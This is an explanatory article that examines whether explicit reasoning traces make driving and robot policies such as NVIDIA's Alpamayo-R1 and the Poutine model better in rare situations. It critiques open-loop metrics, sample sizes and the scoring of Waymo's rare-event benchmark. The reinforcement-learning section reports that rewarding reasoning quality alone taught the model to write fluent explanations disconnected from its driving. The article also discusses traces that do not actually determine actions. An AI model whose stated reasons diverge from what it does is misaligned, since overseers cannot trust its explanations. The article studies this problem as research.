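# Does explicit reasoning make driving and robot policies better in rare situations?

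## Policies that reason before they act, and how to tell whether it helps

In robotics and autonomous driving, a policy is a trained model that turns observations into actions. It takes in camera images and some readings of the machine's own motion, and outputs a path for the car or a movement for the robot arm. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that starts as a model trained on a large amount of internet text and images, which developers then train further on recordings of people driving cars or operating robots.

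Many recent VLAs write a reasoning trace, or chain-of-thought, before they act. The trace may describe the scene, identify the obstacle that matters and state a manoeuvre. Developers often argue that it helps most in situations that the training recordings barely cover. This claim is hard to check because policies that write out their reasoning usually differ from those that don't in other ways, such as their training data and the time they take to make each decision.

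### From camera image to motion

The driving model in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) works in the usual order, reasoning first and then acting. It takes in images from two forward-facing cameras and a short history of the car's own motion. A vision encoder turns each image of 448 by 280 pixels into 160 tokens, the units that a language model processes. The language model reads these tokens and writes a short trace that names a manoeuvre and its cause, such as nudging left because a stopped truck blocks the right side of the lane. The driving model then produces an action, which consists of an acceleration and a curvature (how sharply the car turns) for each of 64 moments, a tenth of a second apart. Equations of vehicle motion convert these numbers into waypoints, the car's positions and headings for roughly the next six seconds. A controller steers the car along the waypoints, and the cycle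 repeats with new images. Some driving models replace the reasons with a meta-action, a short label such as "slow down" or "nudge left".

A policy for a robot arm goes through the same cycle but writes a different kind of text. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) studies Embodied Chain-of-Thought policies, whose reasoning traces follow a fixed outline. Told to move some corn, such a policy first writes a plan (move to the corn, grasp it, lift it). It then writes the current subtask (move to the corn, because it is not yet in the gripper), the movement needed, and image coordinates for boxes around the corn and a nearby carrot. Finally, it outputs the arm's motion.

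Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, write the process as two steps. Let x stand for everything the policy receives, c for the reasoning trace and a for the action. The policy first draws a trace from p(c | x), the probability of each possible text given the input. It then draws an action from p(a | c, x), the probability of each action given both the text and the input. Together:

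p(a, c | x) = p(c | x) × p(a | c, x)

A policy without reasoning chooses its action a from the input x alone, with probability p(a | x). A reasoning policy writes a trace c first, then chooses its action with probability p(a | c, x). Because x still includes the camera images, the part of the network that chooses the action can use the trace or ignore it. If p(a | c, x) is the same for every c, the trace has no effect on the driving, however sensible it sounds.

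These policies produce the action in one of two ways. In the first, the language model continues after the reasoning trace and generates special tokens that stand for motion values. In the second, a separate network, called the action expert, takes the language model's internal state and turns random noise into a smooth motion over a few steps. The expert is much faster. In NVIDIA's timings on one graphics card, generating 127 action tokens took 222 milliseconds, while the expert took under 9.

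### Why reasoning might help in rare situations, and why it might not

*AUTHENTICATION* (2025), a study of rare failures in self-driving cars' perception, describes driving as having a long tail, with a few very common events and many that are each rare. A fleet can record for years and still collect only a few clips of any particular rare event, so a policy that learns by imitation has few examples of it to learn from.

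The language model inside a VLA has learned from much more than driving. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fallen tree across the car's lane. In its trace, the model can reason that the next lane is clear and the centre line is dashed, so the car should change lanes. The argument that reasoning helps is plausible because each of these steps is ordinary, even though the scene as a whole is not. The same applies to odd instructions. One of the robot tasks in *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) is "put away the object that is not a fruit". Once the model has worked out that the object is the toy car, the rest is an ordinary pick-and-place task of the kind that demonstrations cover.

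This is a good argument for building policies on language models but a weaker one for making them write out their reasoning, because what a model has learned about trees and lane markings is in its weights whether or not it produces any text. The case for writing also depends on a premise that Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *$R^3$*, borrow from work on language models: a written trace lets a model spend more computation on a hard problem by breaking it into parts and keeping track of constraints. Whether this benefit carries over from mathematics to steering is an open empirical question.

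The most obvious drawback is delay. NVIDIA's model takes 99 milliseconds per decision, 70 of them to generate a 40-token reasoning trace; the same design without a trace takes 29. At 50 km/h a car covers about a metre in those 70 milliseconds, which seems tolerable. Robot traces are longer and cause longer delays. Chen and colleagues report that, on the same consumer graphics card, a reasoning policy makes 0.3 to 0.5 decisions per second and a plain one makes 3 to 4. Even with faster hardware and optimised software, the reasoning policy makes only about one per second.

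Mistakes in the text can also carry over into the motion, and correcting the text can improve the motion. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes a later model in the same NVIDIA family, Alpamayo 1.5, approaching a yellow left-turn arrow. The model's trace focused on a green light for traffic going straight, and the planned path continued through the turn. When the researchers substituted a corrected trace, the model slowed.

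*In-Context VLA* (2026) argues that training pushes robot models towards fluent writing at the expense of control, because words vastly outnumber action tokens in the training examples. This objection fits long robot traces better than short driving traces such as NVIDIA's, which contain about 40 tokens against 128 action tokens in training.

The last doubt, which the formula raised, is that the text may accompany the action without determining it. Foutter and colleagues separate reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that is faithful, meaning that the stated reasons determined the action. Training a policy to write reasoning traces could improve its performance even if it then decides directly from the image and adds a plausible explanation. Reasoning can also be faithful and still lead the car into the wrong lane.

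### Rare and out-of-distribution

A rare event seldom happens on the road, while an out-of-distribution event is unlike the training data. People often use the terms interchangeably, but developers can make a rare event familiar to a policy by collecting or simulating many examples of it. *RoboTron-Sim* (2025) generates simulated rare scenes for training. *nuReasoning* (2026) searches driving logs for clips in which something unusual forces the car to brake, reroute or otherwise change its behaviour. A policy that trains on thousands of such clips and then passes a test on similar ones has handled rare events, but perhaps no unfamiliar ones. Everyday traffic in a new country, by contrast, may be out-of-distribution for a policy.

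Researchers have to withhold some situations from training to test how a model handles unfamiliar ones. *LongComp* (2025) withholds particular combinations of the car's behavior and that of the surrounding traffic. Prediction error on the withheld combinations rose by an average of 5.0% in one version of the test and 14.7% in another.

In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) found larger effects in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. They point out that CARLA benchmarks usually reuse training scenarios, so a high score can reflect memorisation. Their benchmark includes 100 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a single change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. Across seven learned driving models, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the altered routes than on the familiar ones. The researchers also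 tested a rule-based planner that had access to the simulator's own data and that they had extended to cover the new scenarios. Its success rate fell by only 1.8%, so the altered routes were drivable. In the most extreme scenario, a wall blocked the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. The four models that the researchers analysed in detail went from near-perfect scores to zero.

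Gerstenecker and colleagues let models use general knowledge from pretraining and forbid only training on the new scenarios. This is the right way to test the argument about fallen trees, which depends on scenes being absent from the driving data but covered by the language model's pretraining.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the model plans a path from a recorded scene but doesn't drive it. A program compares the plan with what the human driver did, or with human ratings. In a closed-loop test, the car or robot carries out the actions, in simulation or in reality, and those actions change what the policy observes next, so a car that drifts half a metre to the left has to continue from there.

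The most common open-loop score is the average displacement error (ADE). Take the distance between the planned and the recorded position at each of T moments, and average:

ADE = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T) / T

Many models propose several paths for one scene. The score minADE is then the ADE of whichever path lies closest to the recording.

Suppose a scooter is lying in the lane 15 metres ahead, and the recorded driver swerves left around it. The table shows positions at one-second intervals for the driver and for three paths a model might propose. Each position lists metres forward, then metres to the left.

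| Path | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | Distances from recording | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driver | (5, 0) | (10, 1) | (15, 3) | (20, 3) | – | – |
| A: straight into the scooter | (5, 0) | (10, 0) | (15, 0) | (20, 0) | 0, 1, 3, 3 | 1.75 m |
| B: brakes and stops | (5, 0) | (8, 0) | (9, 0) | (9, 0) | 0, 2.24, 6.71, 11.40 | 5.09 m |
| C: swerves slightly less | (5, 0) | (10, 1) | (15, 2.5) | (20, 2.5) | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 m |

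Path A hits the scooter but scores far better than path B, which is safe. The minADE over the three paths is 0.25 metres, and it stays at 0.25 even if the car would have driven path A. A low minADE therefore means that at least one of the proposed paths was good, but the policy might still choose a different one.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared open-loop and closed-loop scores for seven driving models. Displacement error had no significant correlation with the closed-loop driving score (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.43), though seven models are too few to rule out a moderate link. The model with the smallest error, 0.73 metres, had the second-worst driving score, while the model with the best driving score had an error of 0.92 metres. Open-loop scores that check a plan for collisions, road edges and progress were much better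 predictors, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight models. Even so, one very cautious model ranked third on such a score but fifth in closed-loop driving, where slow driving is penalised.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, attributes the disagreement to the structure of the tests. An open-loop test places the model only in situations that the human driver reached, so the model never has to recover from its own errors. The test also often penalises valid alternatives to the human driver's path, and other road users do not respond to the model's plan. But closed-loop results depend on details of the simulator and the controller.

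### Four explanations of a measured gain

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) reports that models capable of reasoning did better on a set of long-tail driving scenes than standard driving models. The models differ in architecture and training as well, so the result leaves the cause open. A gain like this has four possible explanations, and several can hold at once:

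- The trace helps at run time, by informing the action that follows it.
- Traces are a richer training signal, and the network has learned better internal representations from them.
- The reasoning policy had more data or more computation.
- The gain is an artifact of the benchmark.

The most informative comparison is between runs of the same model, trained with reasoning, with and without its reasoning trace. Because the weights are the same, any difference comes from what the model writes at run time. Chen and colleagues make this possible with reasoning dropout, which leaves the trace out of some training examples so that the policy also learns to act directly. Without that training, the result is harder to interpret, because a model that has always had a trace may do worse without one only because the format has changed. Wu and colleagues use a graded version, cutting the trace off after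 100 or 50 tokens or removing it altogether. Manalu and colleagues keep a trace in place but alter its meaning, which separates the effect of what the text says from the effect of having any text there.

To measure how much training on traces helps, researchers compare two models that learned from the same recordings, one with traces and one without, and have both act without writing anything first. Suppose the model trained without traces succeeds at 60% of rare tasks, while the trace-trained model succeeds at 68% when it acts directly and 70% when it writes a trace first. Eight points of the ten-point gain then come from training and two from writing at run time. If real results look like this, developers can train on traces but skip writing them at run time, which avoids the delay. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) takes this approach.

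Those eight points could still come from extra driving data or longer training. Training the plain model on the same clips for the same number of steps, with paths as the only targets, controls for both. *Alpamayo-R1* includes a baseline trained on the same clips with paths alone. To test whether extra computation at run time helps by itself, Chen and colleagues insert about as many meaningless "thinking tokens" as a trace would contain. Even with these controls, a policy may gain from another model's knowledge of the task rather than from reasoning itself, because a stronger model often writes the training traces (Gemini 3 Flash in the work of Wu and colleagues).

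To rule out benchmark artifacts, evaluators need to change the test itself. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a small network given only the car's speed and acceleration matched the best open-loop results on nuScenes, a standard driving dataset. Blanking the camera images is therefore a useful check. If a reasoning policy keeps its advantage without them, that advantage cannot come from better understanding of the scene. Paired routes like those in *Fail2Drive* guard against policies that have memorised scenarios. Evaluators can check displacement scores by executing the planned trajectories. The survey recommends supporting any strong claim with at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test in which other traffic reacts.

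## Alpamayo-R1: the same driving model trained with and without reasons

NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 includes one of the more direct comparisons of driving with and without reasoning. The company pretrained a driving policy, then fine-tuned copies of it on the same clips. One copy learned to output only a path, another to write a meta-action before the path, and a third, Alpamayo-R1 itself, to write out its reasons first. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that the reasoning copy planned best, with the largest advantage in hard scenes.

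### Chain of Causation labels

NVIDIA calls its reasoning data Chain of Causation. Its engineers had found that some explanations in earlier driving datasets were too vague to imply any action, such as a warning to be cautious. Others cited things with no bearing on the decision, such as sunny weather. Probably the most damaging fault was that labellers saw the whole clip and sometimes cited events that happened after the decision. A model trained on these explanations learns to name causes it cannot yet see.

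To build the new dataset, software searches 20-second recordings for clips with a clear decision. In some, the driver reacts to something, for example by braking behind a slowing car or moving over for traffic cones. In others, the driver prepares to act, for example by waiting for a gap before changing lanes. For reactions, the label usually describes the moment half a second before the car starts to respond.

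A human labeller then works in two stages. In the first, the labeller looks only at the two seconds before that moment and lists whatever could matter to the decision, such as a pedestrian or the state of a traffic light. In the second, the labeller watches the next six seconds to see what the driver did, and records the decision by choosing at most one of seven options for speed, such as yielding, and at most one of eight for steering, such as nudging within the lane. Finally, the labeller writes a trace that explains the decision using only causes from the first stage. In the trace for one all-way stop, the car is waiting at the sign while a black SUV and a white car cross, and will probably go after them.

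The dataset contains 700,000 video segments. People label only about a tenth of the data, and NVIDIA uses a large vision-language model such as GPT-5 to label the rest. The model receives the video at two frames per second, the car's recorded path, and a list of meta-actions that simple rules extract from that path. Like the human labelers, it is instructed to use the future only to identify the decision, not its causes.

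People or GPT-5 write the labels after the fact, without access to the driver's actual reasons, so each trace gives a plausible cause for a known action. NVIDIA checked the traces by having GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about them on an evaluation set of 2,000 examples. GPT-5's judgements agreed with human ones 92% of the time. Structured traces scored 132.8% higher for cause and effect than free-form ones. This shows that the structured text is better, but the test didn't measure whether a model trained on it drives better.

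### The backbone, the action expert and fine-tuning

Alpamayo-R1 is built on Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA taught physical common sense by training it on 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video. The training data include 24,700 driving videos, some with reasoning traces from the language model DeepSeek-R1. NVIDIA later added 100,000 driving examples that mark the important objects and explain the next action. In a separate test of model size, the smallest version, with 0.5 billion parameters, uses a general-purpose Qwen2.5 language model instead of Cosmos-Reason.

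The policy learns to drive from a collection of 80,000 hours of recordings from 25 countries, with the test regions kept apart from the training regions. At this stage the language model learns to output paths as action tokens. Fine-tuning on Chain of Causation data then teaches it to write a trace first. In the notation of the previous section, with x for the input, c for the trace and a for the action, the training loss for one example is:

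loss = −log p(c | x) − log p(a | c, x)

The first term rewards the model for reproducing the label's reasons, and the second for predicting the recorded action given those reasons. Because the second term always uses the label's trace, the model is not trained to handle errors in its own trace, which it has to rely on at run time.

The action expert learns to produce the final path by a method called flow matching. Take the recorded sequence of controls a and some random noise ε, and mix them in proportion t, a number between 0 and 1:

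aₜ = t × a + (1 − t) × ε

The expert receives the mixture and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded controls. At run time it starts from pure noise and takes ten small steps in the directions it predicts, or five when speed matters. At each step it also uses the language model's stored internal state, which covers the images, the car's past motion and the reasons. NVIDIA blocks the expert's training signal from reaching the language model, so errors in the expert's paths do not change how the language model reasons.

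### Path only, meta-action and full reasons

The main results are open-loop. The table gives minADE in metres over six seconds, for the best of six proposed paths. "Route" means the model also received navigation information.

| Test scenes | Model | Path only | Meta-action, then path | Reasons, then path | Gain from reasons over path only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no route | 0.5B | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 | 1.6% |
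| Ordinary, no route | 3B | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 | 7.0% |
| Ordinary, with route | 0.5B | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 | 4.8% |
| Hard, with route | 0.5B | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 | 12.7% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that reasoning helps more in hard scenes, because the model size and the inputs are the same. The gain rises from 0.040 metres in ordinary scenes to 0.126 in hard ones. It is also larger over six seconds than over three. Over three seconds, the error in hard scenes falls by only 8%, from 0.315 to 0.290 metres. One would expect this if the reasons help the model choose a manoeuvre more than they help it steer precisely.

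For the small model without route information, the gain from reasoning is only 0.016 metres, which is too small to mean much. The copy that writes meta-actions is 0.017 metres worse than the path-only copy. NVIDIA doesn't report how much results vary between repeated training runs, so either difference could be noise. For comparison, giving the path-only model a route cuts its error by 14%. NVIDIA quotes a 4.1% improvement for this setting, but that is relative to the model before any fine-tuning, and more than half of it came from fine-tuning on the extra clips with paths alone.

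In hard scenes, the meta-action accounts for about half of the improvement (0.066 of 0.126 metres). For the 3B model in ordinary scenes, it accounts for almost three-quarters. Rules compute the meta-action labels from the recorded path, so the labels contain no outside knowledge. They may help simply because the model first chooses an action, such as braking or steering left, and then works out the details. The full traces add causes, most of which come from a much larger model, so the rest of the gain could reflect either reasoning or knowledge about traffic from the larger model's labels.

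*Alpamayo-R1* does not test a model trained with reasons and then run without them, so the 12.7% combines the effect of training on reasons with the effect of writing them at run time. NVIDIA also did not give the path-only copy meaningless tokens to match the reasoning copy's extra computation.

Reasoning could also lower minADE just by making the six predicted paths more varied. A model that writes a new trace for each attempt might yield in one and go first in another. NVIDIA could have tested this by reporting the error of the single most likely path for all three copies, but it reports only minADE.

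*Alpamayo-R1* also doesn't explain how NVIDIA chose the hard scenes. It describes them as challenging long-tail cases and as scenes that "intuitively require complex reasoning", but gives no selection rule or count. If engineers picked scenes in which reasoning seemed useful, the result may not apply to rare events in general. If they instead picked scenes in which an earlier path-only model had failed, the path-only copy started at a disadvantage. The "ordinary" scenes are held-out Chain of Causation clips, which all contain a clear decision, so they are not a random sample of driving either.

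The hard scenes are also not clearly out-of-distribution. They come from regions outside the training set, but the fine-tuning data deliberately includes construction zones, sudden cut-ins and erratic drivers. The comparison shows better planning in difficult but broadly familiar kinds of scenes, and it includes nothing like the altered routes in *Fail2Drive*.

### Seventy-five simulated scenes

NVIDIA runs its closed-loop tests in AlpaSim, its open-source simulator. It reconstructs recorded drives in 3D so it can render what the cameras would see if the car left its original path. Other vehicles and pedestrians repeat their recorded movements and do not respond to the car.

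NVIDIA selected 75 scenes of 20 seconds each for their dense interactions between road users. A run ends when the car leaves the drivable area or has a close encounter with another road user. The AlpaSim score is the average distance in kilometres between these events. The at-fault version counts only the close encounters that the car is responsible for.

| Measure | Path only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
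| Off-road rate | 17 ± 3% | 11 ± 2% |
| Close encounter rate | 4 ± 3% | 3 ± 2% |
| AlpaSim score (km) | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
| AlpaSim score, at fault (km) | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |

NVIDIA's summary of *Alpamayo-R1* presents these results as a 35% reduction in off-road driving and a 25% reduction in close encounters. The 25% reduction is a difference of about one scene out of 75, from three (4%) to roughly two (3%). The at-fault score hardly changed, so any improvement came from staying on the road. Staying on the road matters, but it isn't obvious that a car needs to reason about other people's intentions to do it.

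A standard formula gives the number of scenes needed to detect such differences reliably. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true failure rates of the two models. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs n independent scenes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives about 5,300 scenes per model for close encounters, where the rates are 4% and 3% (7.85 × 0.0675 / 0.0001), and about 520 for off-road driving, where they are 17% and 11% (7.85 × 0.239 / 0.0036).

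Because both models drove the same 75 scenes, a paired comparison controls for scene difficulty and needs fewer scenes. Only scenes in which one model fails and the other succeeds count as evidence. If the path-only model alone left the road in 8% of scenes and the reasoning model alone did in 2%, about 215 scenes would be enough. In the most favourable case, in which the reasoning model never fails where the path-only model succeeds, about 130 would be enough.

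NVIDIA reports only totals, which come to about 13 off-road scenes for the path-only model and 8 for the reasoning model. Even if the reasoning model fixed five of those 13 scenes and went off-road in no new ones, an exact test would give p = 0.06. The reduction in off-road driving is therefore suggestive, and the reduction in close encounters is no evidence that reasoning helps. Repeated runs of the same scenes would reduce the randomness within each scene, but 75 scenes would still be a small sample of difficult traffic.

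The simulator also limits what the test can show. Rendered images become less reliable far from the recorded path, so NVIDIA excludes events that occur after the car has strayed more than four metres from it. If a car avoids an obstacle by an unusual route and then hits something, the collision may not be counted. Replayed traffic also doesn't react to the car, and many interactions depend on how others respond.

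Another NVIDIA experiment compared two ways of producing the path, with the same model size and training data. Replacing token-by-token generation with the action expert's flow matching raised the at-fault score from 0.59 ± 0.17 to 1.27 ± 0.34. The settings differ from those of the reasoning test, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but changing the decoder seems to have mattered far more for close encounters than the reasons did.

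NVIDIA also drove a test car with Alpamayo-R1 on city streets and reports that the model handled complex situations without human intervention. NVIDIA did not test the path-only model on the same streets for comparison.

### Rewards for reasoning, consistency and safety

Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate labels, but it does not make the path follow the reasons. NVIDIA addresses this with reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at every training scene, each with a reasoning trace and a path. The algorithm rewards each attempt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its fine-tuned version. Because this training takes a lot of compute, NVIDIA concentrates on scenes where the probabilities the model assigns to its attempts conflict with their rewards, and mixes in a similar number of random scenes.

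The reward has three parts:

- **Reasoning quality.** A large reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or a version of Cosmos-Reason, compares the trace with the label and grades it from 0 to 5 on the behaviour described and the causes given.
- **Consistency.** Rules convert the path into meta-actions and check them against the manoeuvre in the trace. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match and 0 otherwise, including when the rules cannot interpret the trace.
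- **Safety and path quality.** Penalties apply for distance from the human driver's path, for collisions and for jerky motion.

NVIDIA tested the parts by adding them one at a time to a fine-tuned 0.5B model. The table shows results for the most likely of the model's six attempts.

| Training | ADE (m) | Reasoning grade | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
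| + reasoning reward | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + reasoning and consistency rewards | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| + reasoning, consistency and safety rewards | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Before reinforcement learning (first row), the planned path matched the stated manoeuvre in only 62% of cases. Some of the mismatches may be traces that the rules could not interpret, but with so many, following the stated reasons is unlikely to explain all of the model's improvement in the earlier comparison. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the trace described stopping at a stop sign and then moving off, but the planned path stopped halfway and never resumed.

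Rewarding reasoning quality alone raised the reasoning grade from 3.1 to 4.5 but made the driving slightly less accurate and less consistent with the written reasoning. NVIDIA concludes that the model had learned to write fluent explanations that were disconnected from its actions. Some of the rise in the grade is expected, since the same critic supplied the reward and graded the traces. Close encounters did fall from 6.9% to 5.8%, so the reward had some benefit.

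Adding the consistency reward raised consistency to 0.85 and cut the error to 1.92 metres. A model can earn this reward by changing its path to fit its reasons or its reasons to fit its path. The reasoning grade stayed at 4.5 while the paths moved closer to the human driver's, even though neither reward measures that distance. This suggests that the model at least partly changed its paths to fit good reasons.

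The safety reward had the largest effect on close encounters, reducing them from 6.2% to 3.7%. A direct penalty for collisions should have this effect, and it may not need reasoning to do so. NVIDIA did not give the path-only model the same reinforcement learning with the safety reward, so we can't tell from this experiment whether writing reasons made that training more effective.

### Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 Super

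NVIDIA has since released larger Alpamayo models, and the first public version has 10 billion parameters. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo R1 10B* reports an AlpaSim score of 0.73 ± 0.01 on 910 scenes and a minADE of 1.22 metres on 937 hard scenes. The original tests used different scenes, so these results do not show whether the larger model drives better.

Its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, is about the same size, with a backbone of 8.2 billion parameters and an action expert of 2.3 billion, according to Renesas' *Alpamayo1.5-10B*. According to the third-party guide *NVIDIA Alpamayo*, Alpamayo 1.5 was the first released model to receive the reinforcement learning described above. The catalogue page *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* repeats the improvement from 0.994 to 0.868 metres, but that result belongs to the 0.5B model, and a leftover note beside it reads "update the number when have 10B model".

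Alpamayo 2 Super, released in August 2026, is more than three times as large. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter backbone, about 115,000 hours of driving video and 3.7 million Chain of Causation traces. The model can use up to seven cameras, compared with two in the original experiments. It can also answer questions about a scene and write reasoning labels for new clips. It is too large for ordinary use in a car, and NVIDIA suggests running it offline as a teacher for smaller models.

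In NVIDIA's open-loop test on 1,434 challenging samples, Alpamayo 2 Super barely improves on Alpamayo 1.5, with a minADE of 0.911 metres against 0.916. The difference in closed-loop driving is larger, with AlpaSim scores of 1.50 ± 0.13 against 1.37 ± 0.10 on 913 scenes, though the error ranges overlap. With 913 scenes rather than 75, a test could detect a fall in off-road driving from 17% to 11%, but without pairing results by scene it would still be far too small to distinguish close encounter rates of 4% and 3%. On NVIDIA's benchmark of driving explanations, Alpamayo 2 Super scores 0.433, Alpamayo 1.5 scores 0.414, and the general-purpose model GPT-5.5 scores 0.502.

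None of these published results compares an Alpamayo model with a version of itself that does not write reasons. The larger models differ from their predecessors in size, data and training, so their progress is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. Outside researchers have tested that effect more directly by editing the reasoning traces of Alpamayo models and checking whether the path changes, as a later section describes. NVIDIA's training tools now include AlpaGym, which runs reinforcement learning inside AlpaSim. The simple starting reward NVIDIA recommends for it combines route progress with penalties for serious safety failures, and does not score the reasoning text.

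## Waymo's benchmark of rare driving events

The robotaxi company Waymo runs a public test of rare driving events that any team can enter. Waymo published its rules for selecting scenes, whereas NVIDIA did not explain how it chose Alpamayo-R1's hard scenes. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's dataset, the Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving, which the paper's conference abstract calls Rare-E2E. An end-to-end model goes directly from camera images to a planned path. Models with and without language compete on the same scenes, so the results give some idea of how much reasoning matters, although the entries also differ in data and training.

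The dataset has 4,021 recordings of 20 seconds each. That comes to 22.3 hours, though Xu and colleagues put the total at about 12. The training recordings alone last 11 hours.

### How Waymo found the events

Waymo's driving logs have automatic labels for objects, maps and predicted motion. Software searches these labels for events such as a road closure that changes the route or an open car door in a narrow lane. In a check on 6.39 million miles of driving, the search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of those miles, which gives the published figure of 0.03%. That figure covers all the events together, so each kind is rarer. The challenge page, Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, gives 0.003%, but the mileage supports 0.03%.

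Waymo sorts the recordings into 11 clusters: construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, multi-lane manoeuvres, single-lane manoeuvres, cut-ins, debris (including animals and flooded roads), special vehicles such as ambulances, "Spotlight", and others. Spotlight contains challenging scenes that Waymo found by searching its database with Google's Gemini model and then selected by hand.

The benchmark has 2,037 recordings for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. In the test, teams receive the first 12 seconds of each recording and plan the next five.

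The test events are rare on the road, but most are not out-of-distribution for a model fine-tuned on the training set, because the events in all three sets were chosen by the same rules. The particular object in the road may still be new to the model, and some cities appear only in the test set. Xu and colleagues report no separate scores for those cities.

### The Rater Feedback Score

For each scene, human raters pick a critical moment, when the event is visible and the car has just begun to respond. A motion-prediction model generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds, and software narrows these to about a dozen. The raters choose three, including at least one good one, and score each from 0 to 10.

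Each path starts with 10 points. It loses two for each fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more when faults combine. Without these extra deductions, a path on which the car reacts too late and crashes would keep six points, the minimum that Waymo associates with a safe path.

The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) compares a model's plan with the three rated paths at 3 and 5 seconds. Around each rated path lies a trust region, within which the plan receives the path's full score. The region's half-width τ_lat is 1.0 metre at 3 seconds and 1.8 metres at 5 seconds. Its half-length τ_lng is four times as large. Both shrink at low speed. For an initial speed v between 1.4 and 11 metres per second, the formula multiplies them by

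scale(v) = 0.5 + 0.5 × (v − 1.4) / (11 − 1.4)

Below that range the scale is 0.5, and above it 1. Outside the region, the score decays exponentially. If the plan is Δ_lng metres off lengthways and Δ_lat metres off sideways from a path rated s, it earns

s × 0.1^max(r − 1, 0), where r = max(Δ_lng / τ_lng, Δ_lat / τ_lat)

Only the best of the plan's three scores counts at each time. The RFS is the average of the two best scores, with a minimum of 4. Waymo then averages the results over the 11 clusters, giving each cluster equal weight regardless of its size.

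In the earlier example, a scooter lies 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 5 metres per second. The scale is 0.6875, so the trust region extends 0.69 metres to each side at 3 seconds and 1.24 metres at 5 seconds. Suppose the raters scored the human driver's swerve 10, braking and stopping 8, and driving into the scooter 2. The table extends the earlier paths to 5 seconds and adds a fourth path, D.

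| Plan | At 3 s | At 5 s | Score at 3 s | Score at 5 s | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: straight into the scooter | (15, 0) | (25, 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B: brakes and stops | (9, 0) | (9, 0) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C: swerves half a metre less | (15, 2.5) | (25, 2.5) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| D: swerves a metre less | (15, 2) | (25, 2) | 3.5 | 10 | 6.8 |

For path D at 3 seconds, r is 1 / 0.6875 = 1.45, and 10 × 0.1^0.45 is about 3.5. Displacement error ranked the crash above the safe stop, and the RFS corrects this.

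The score still has limitations. It checks a plan at only two moments, so a plan that clips a pedestrian after two seconds can earn 10. A sensible manoeuvre that resembles none of the three rated paths gets 4, the same as a crash. Like any open-loop score, the RFS also does not measure how a model recovers from its own mistakes.

In the supplement to *WOD-E2E*, Waymo checks the ratings in a simulator, where a car follows the rated paths while other road users react to it. The raters' favourite path also performed best in the simulator in 82% of cases, compared with 51% for the path ranked best by displacement error. This supports the raters' judgement but does not test the decay or the floor, which determine the score of any plan that falls between the rated paths.

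### Poutine with and without reasoning

Waymo (2025) ran a public challenge on the dataset from 31 March to 22 May 2025. Poutine, a model with 3 billion parameters from researchers in Montreal, came first with 7.99, although the rules barred Quebec residents from the prize. Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025), in *Poutine*, describe its training:

- **Japanese driving.** The model, which starts as the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL, trains on CoVLA, a dataset with 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan.
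- **Waymo's rare events.** It then trains on the 11 hours in the WOD-E2E training set. The result is Poutine-Base.
- **Reinforcement learning.** Finally, it practises on the 479 validation scenes that have human ratings, with the RFS as its reward.

In the first two stages, half of the training frames come with a reasoning trace that lists the critical objects, explains the manoeuvre and gives a meta-action. A model with 72 billion parameters wrote these traces after it was given the path the human driver went on to take. The other half of the frames have only a path, which amounts to reasoning dropout.

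This makes a fair comparison possible. On the validation set, before reinforcement learning, Rowe and colleagues found:

| Training data | Trained on traces | Writes a trace at run time | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan only | Yes | No | 7.74 |
| Waymo only | Yes | No | 7.95 |
| Both | No | No | 7.94 |
| Both | Yes | No | 8.12 |
| Both | Yes | Yes | 8.08 |
| *Recorded human driver* | – | – | 8.13 |

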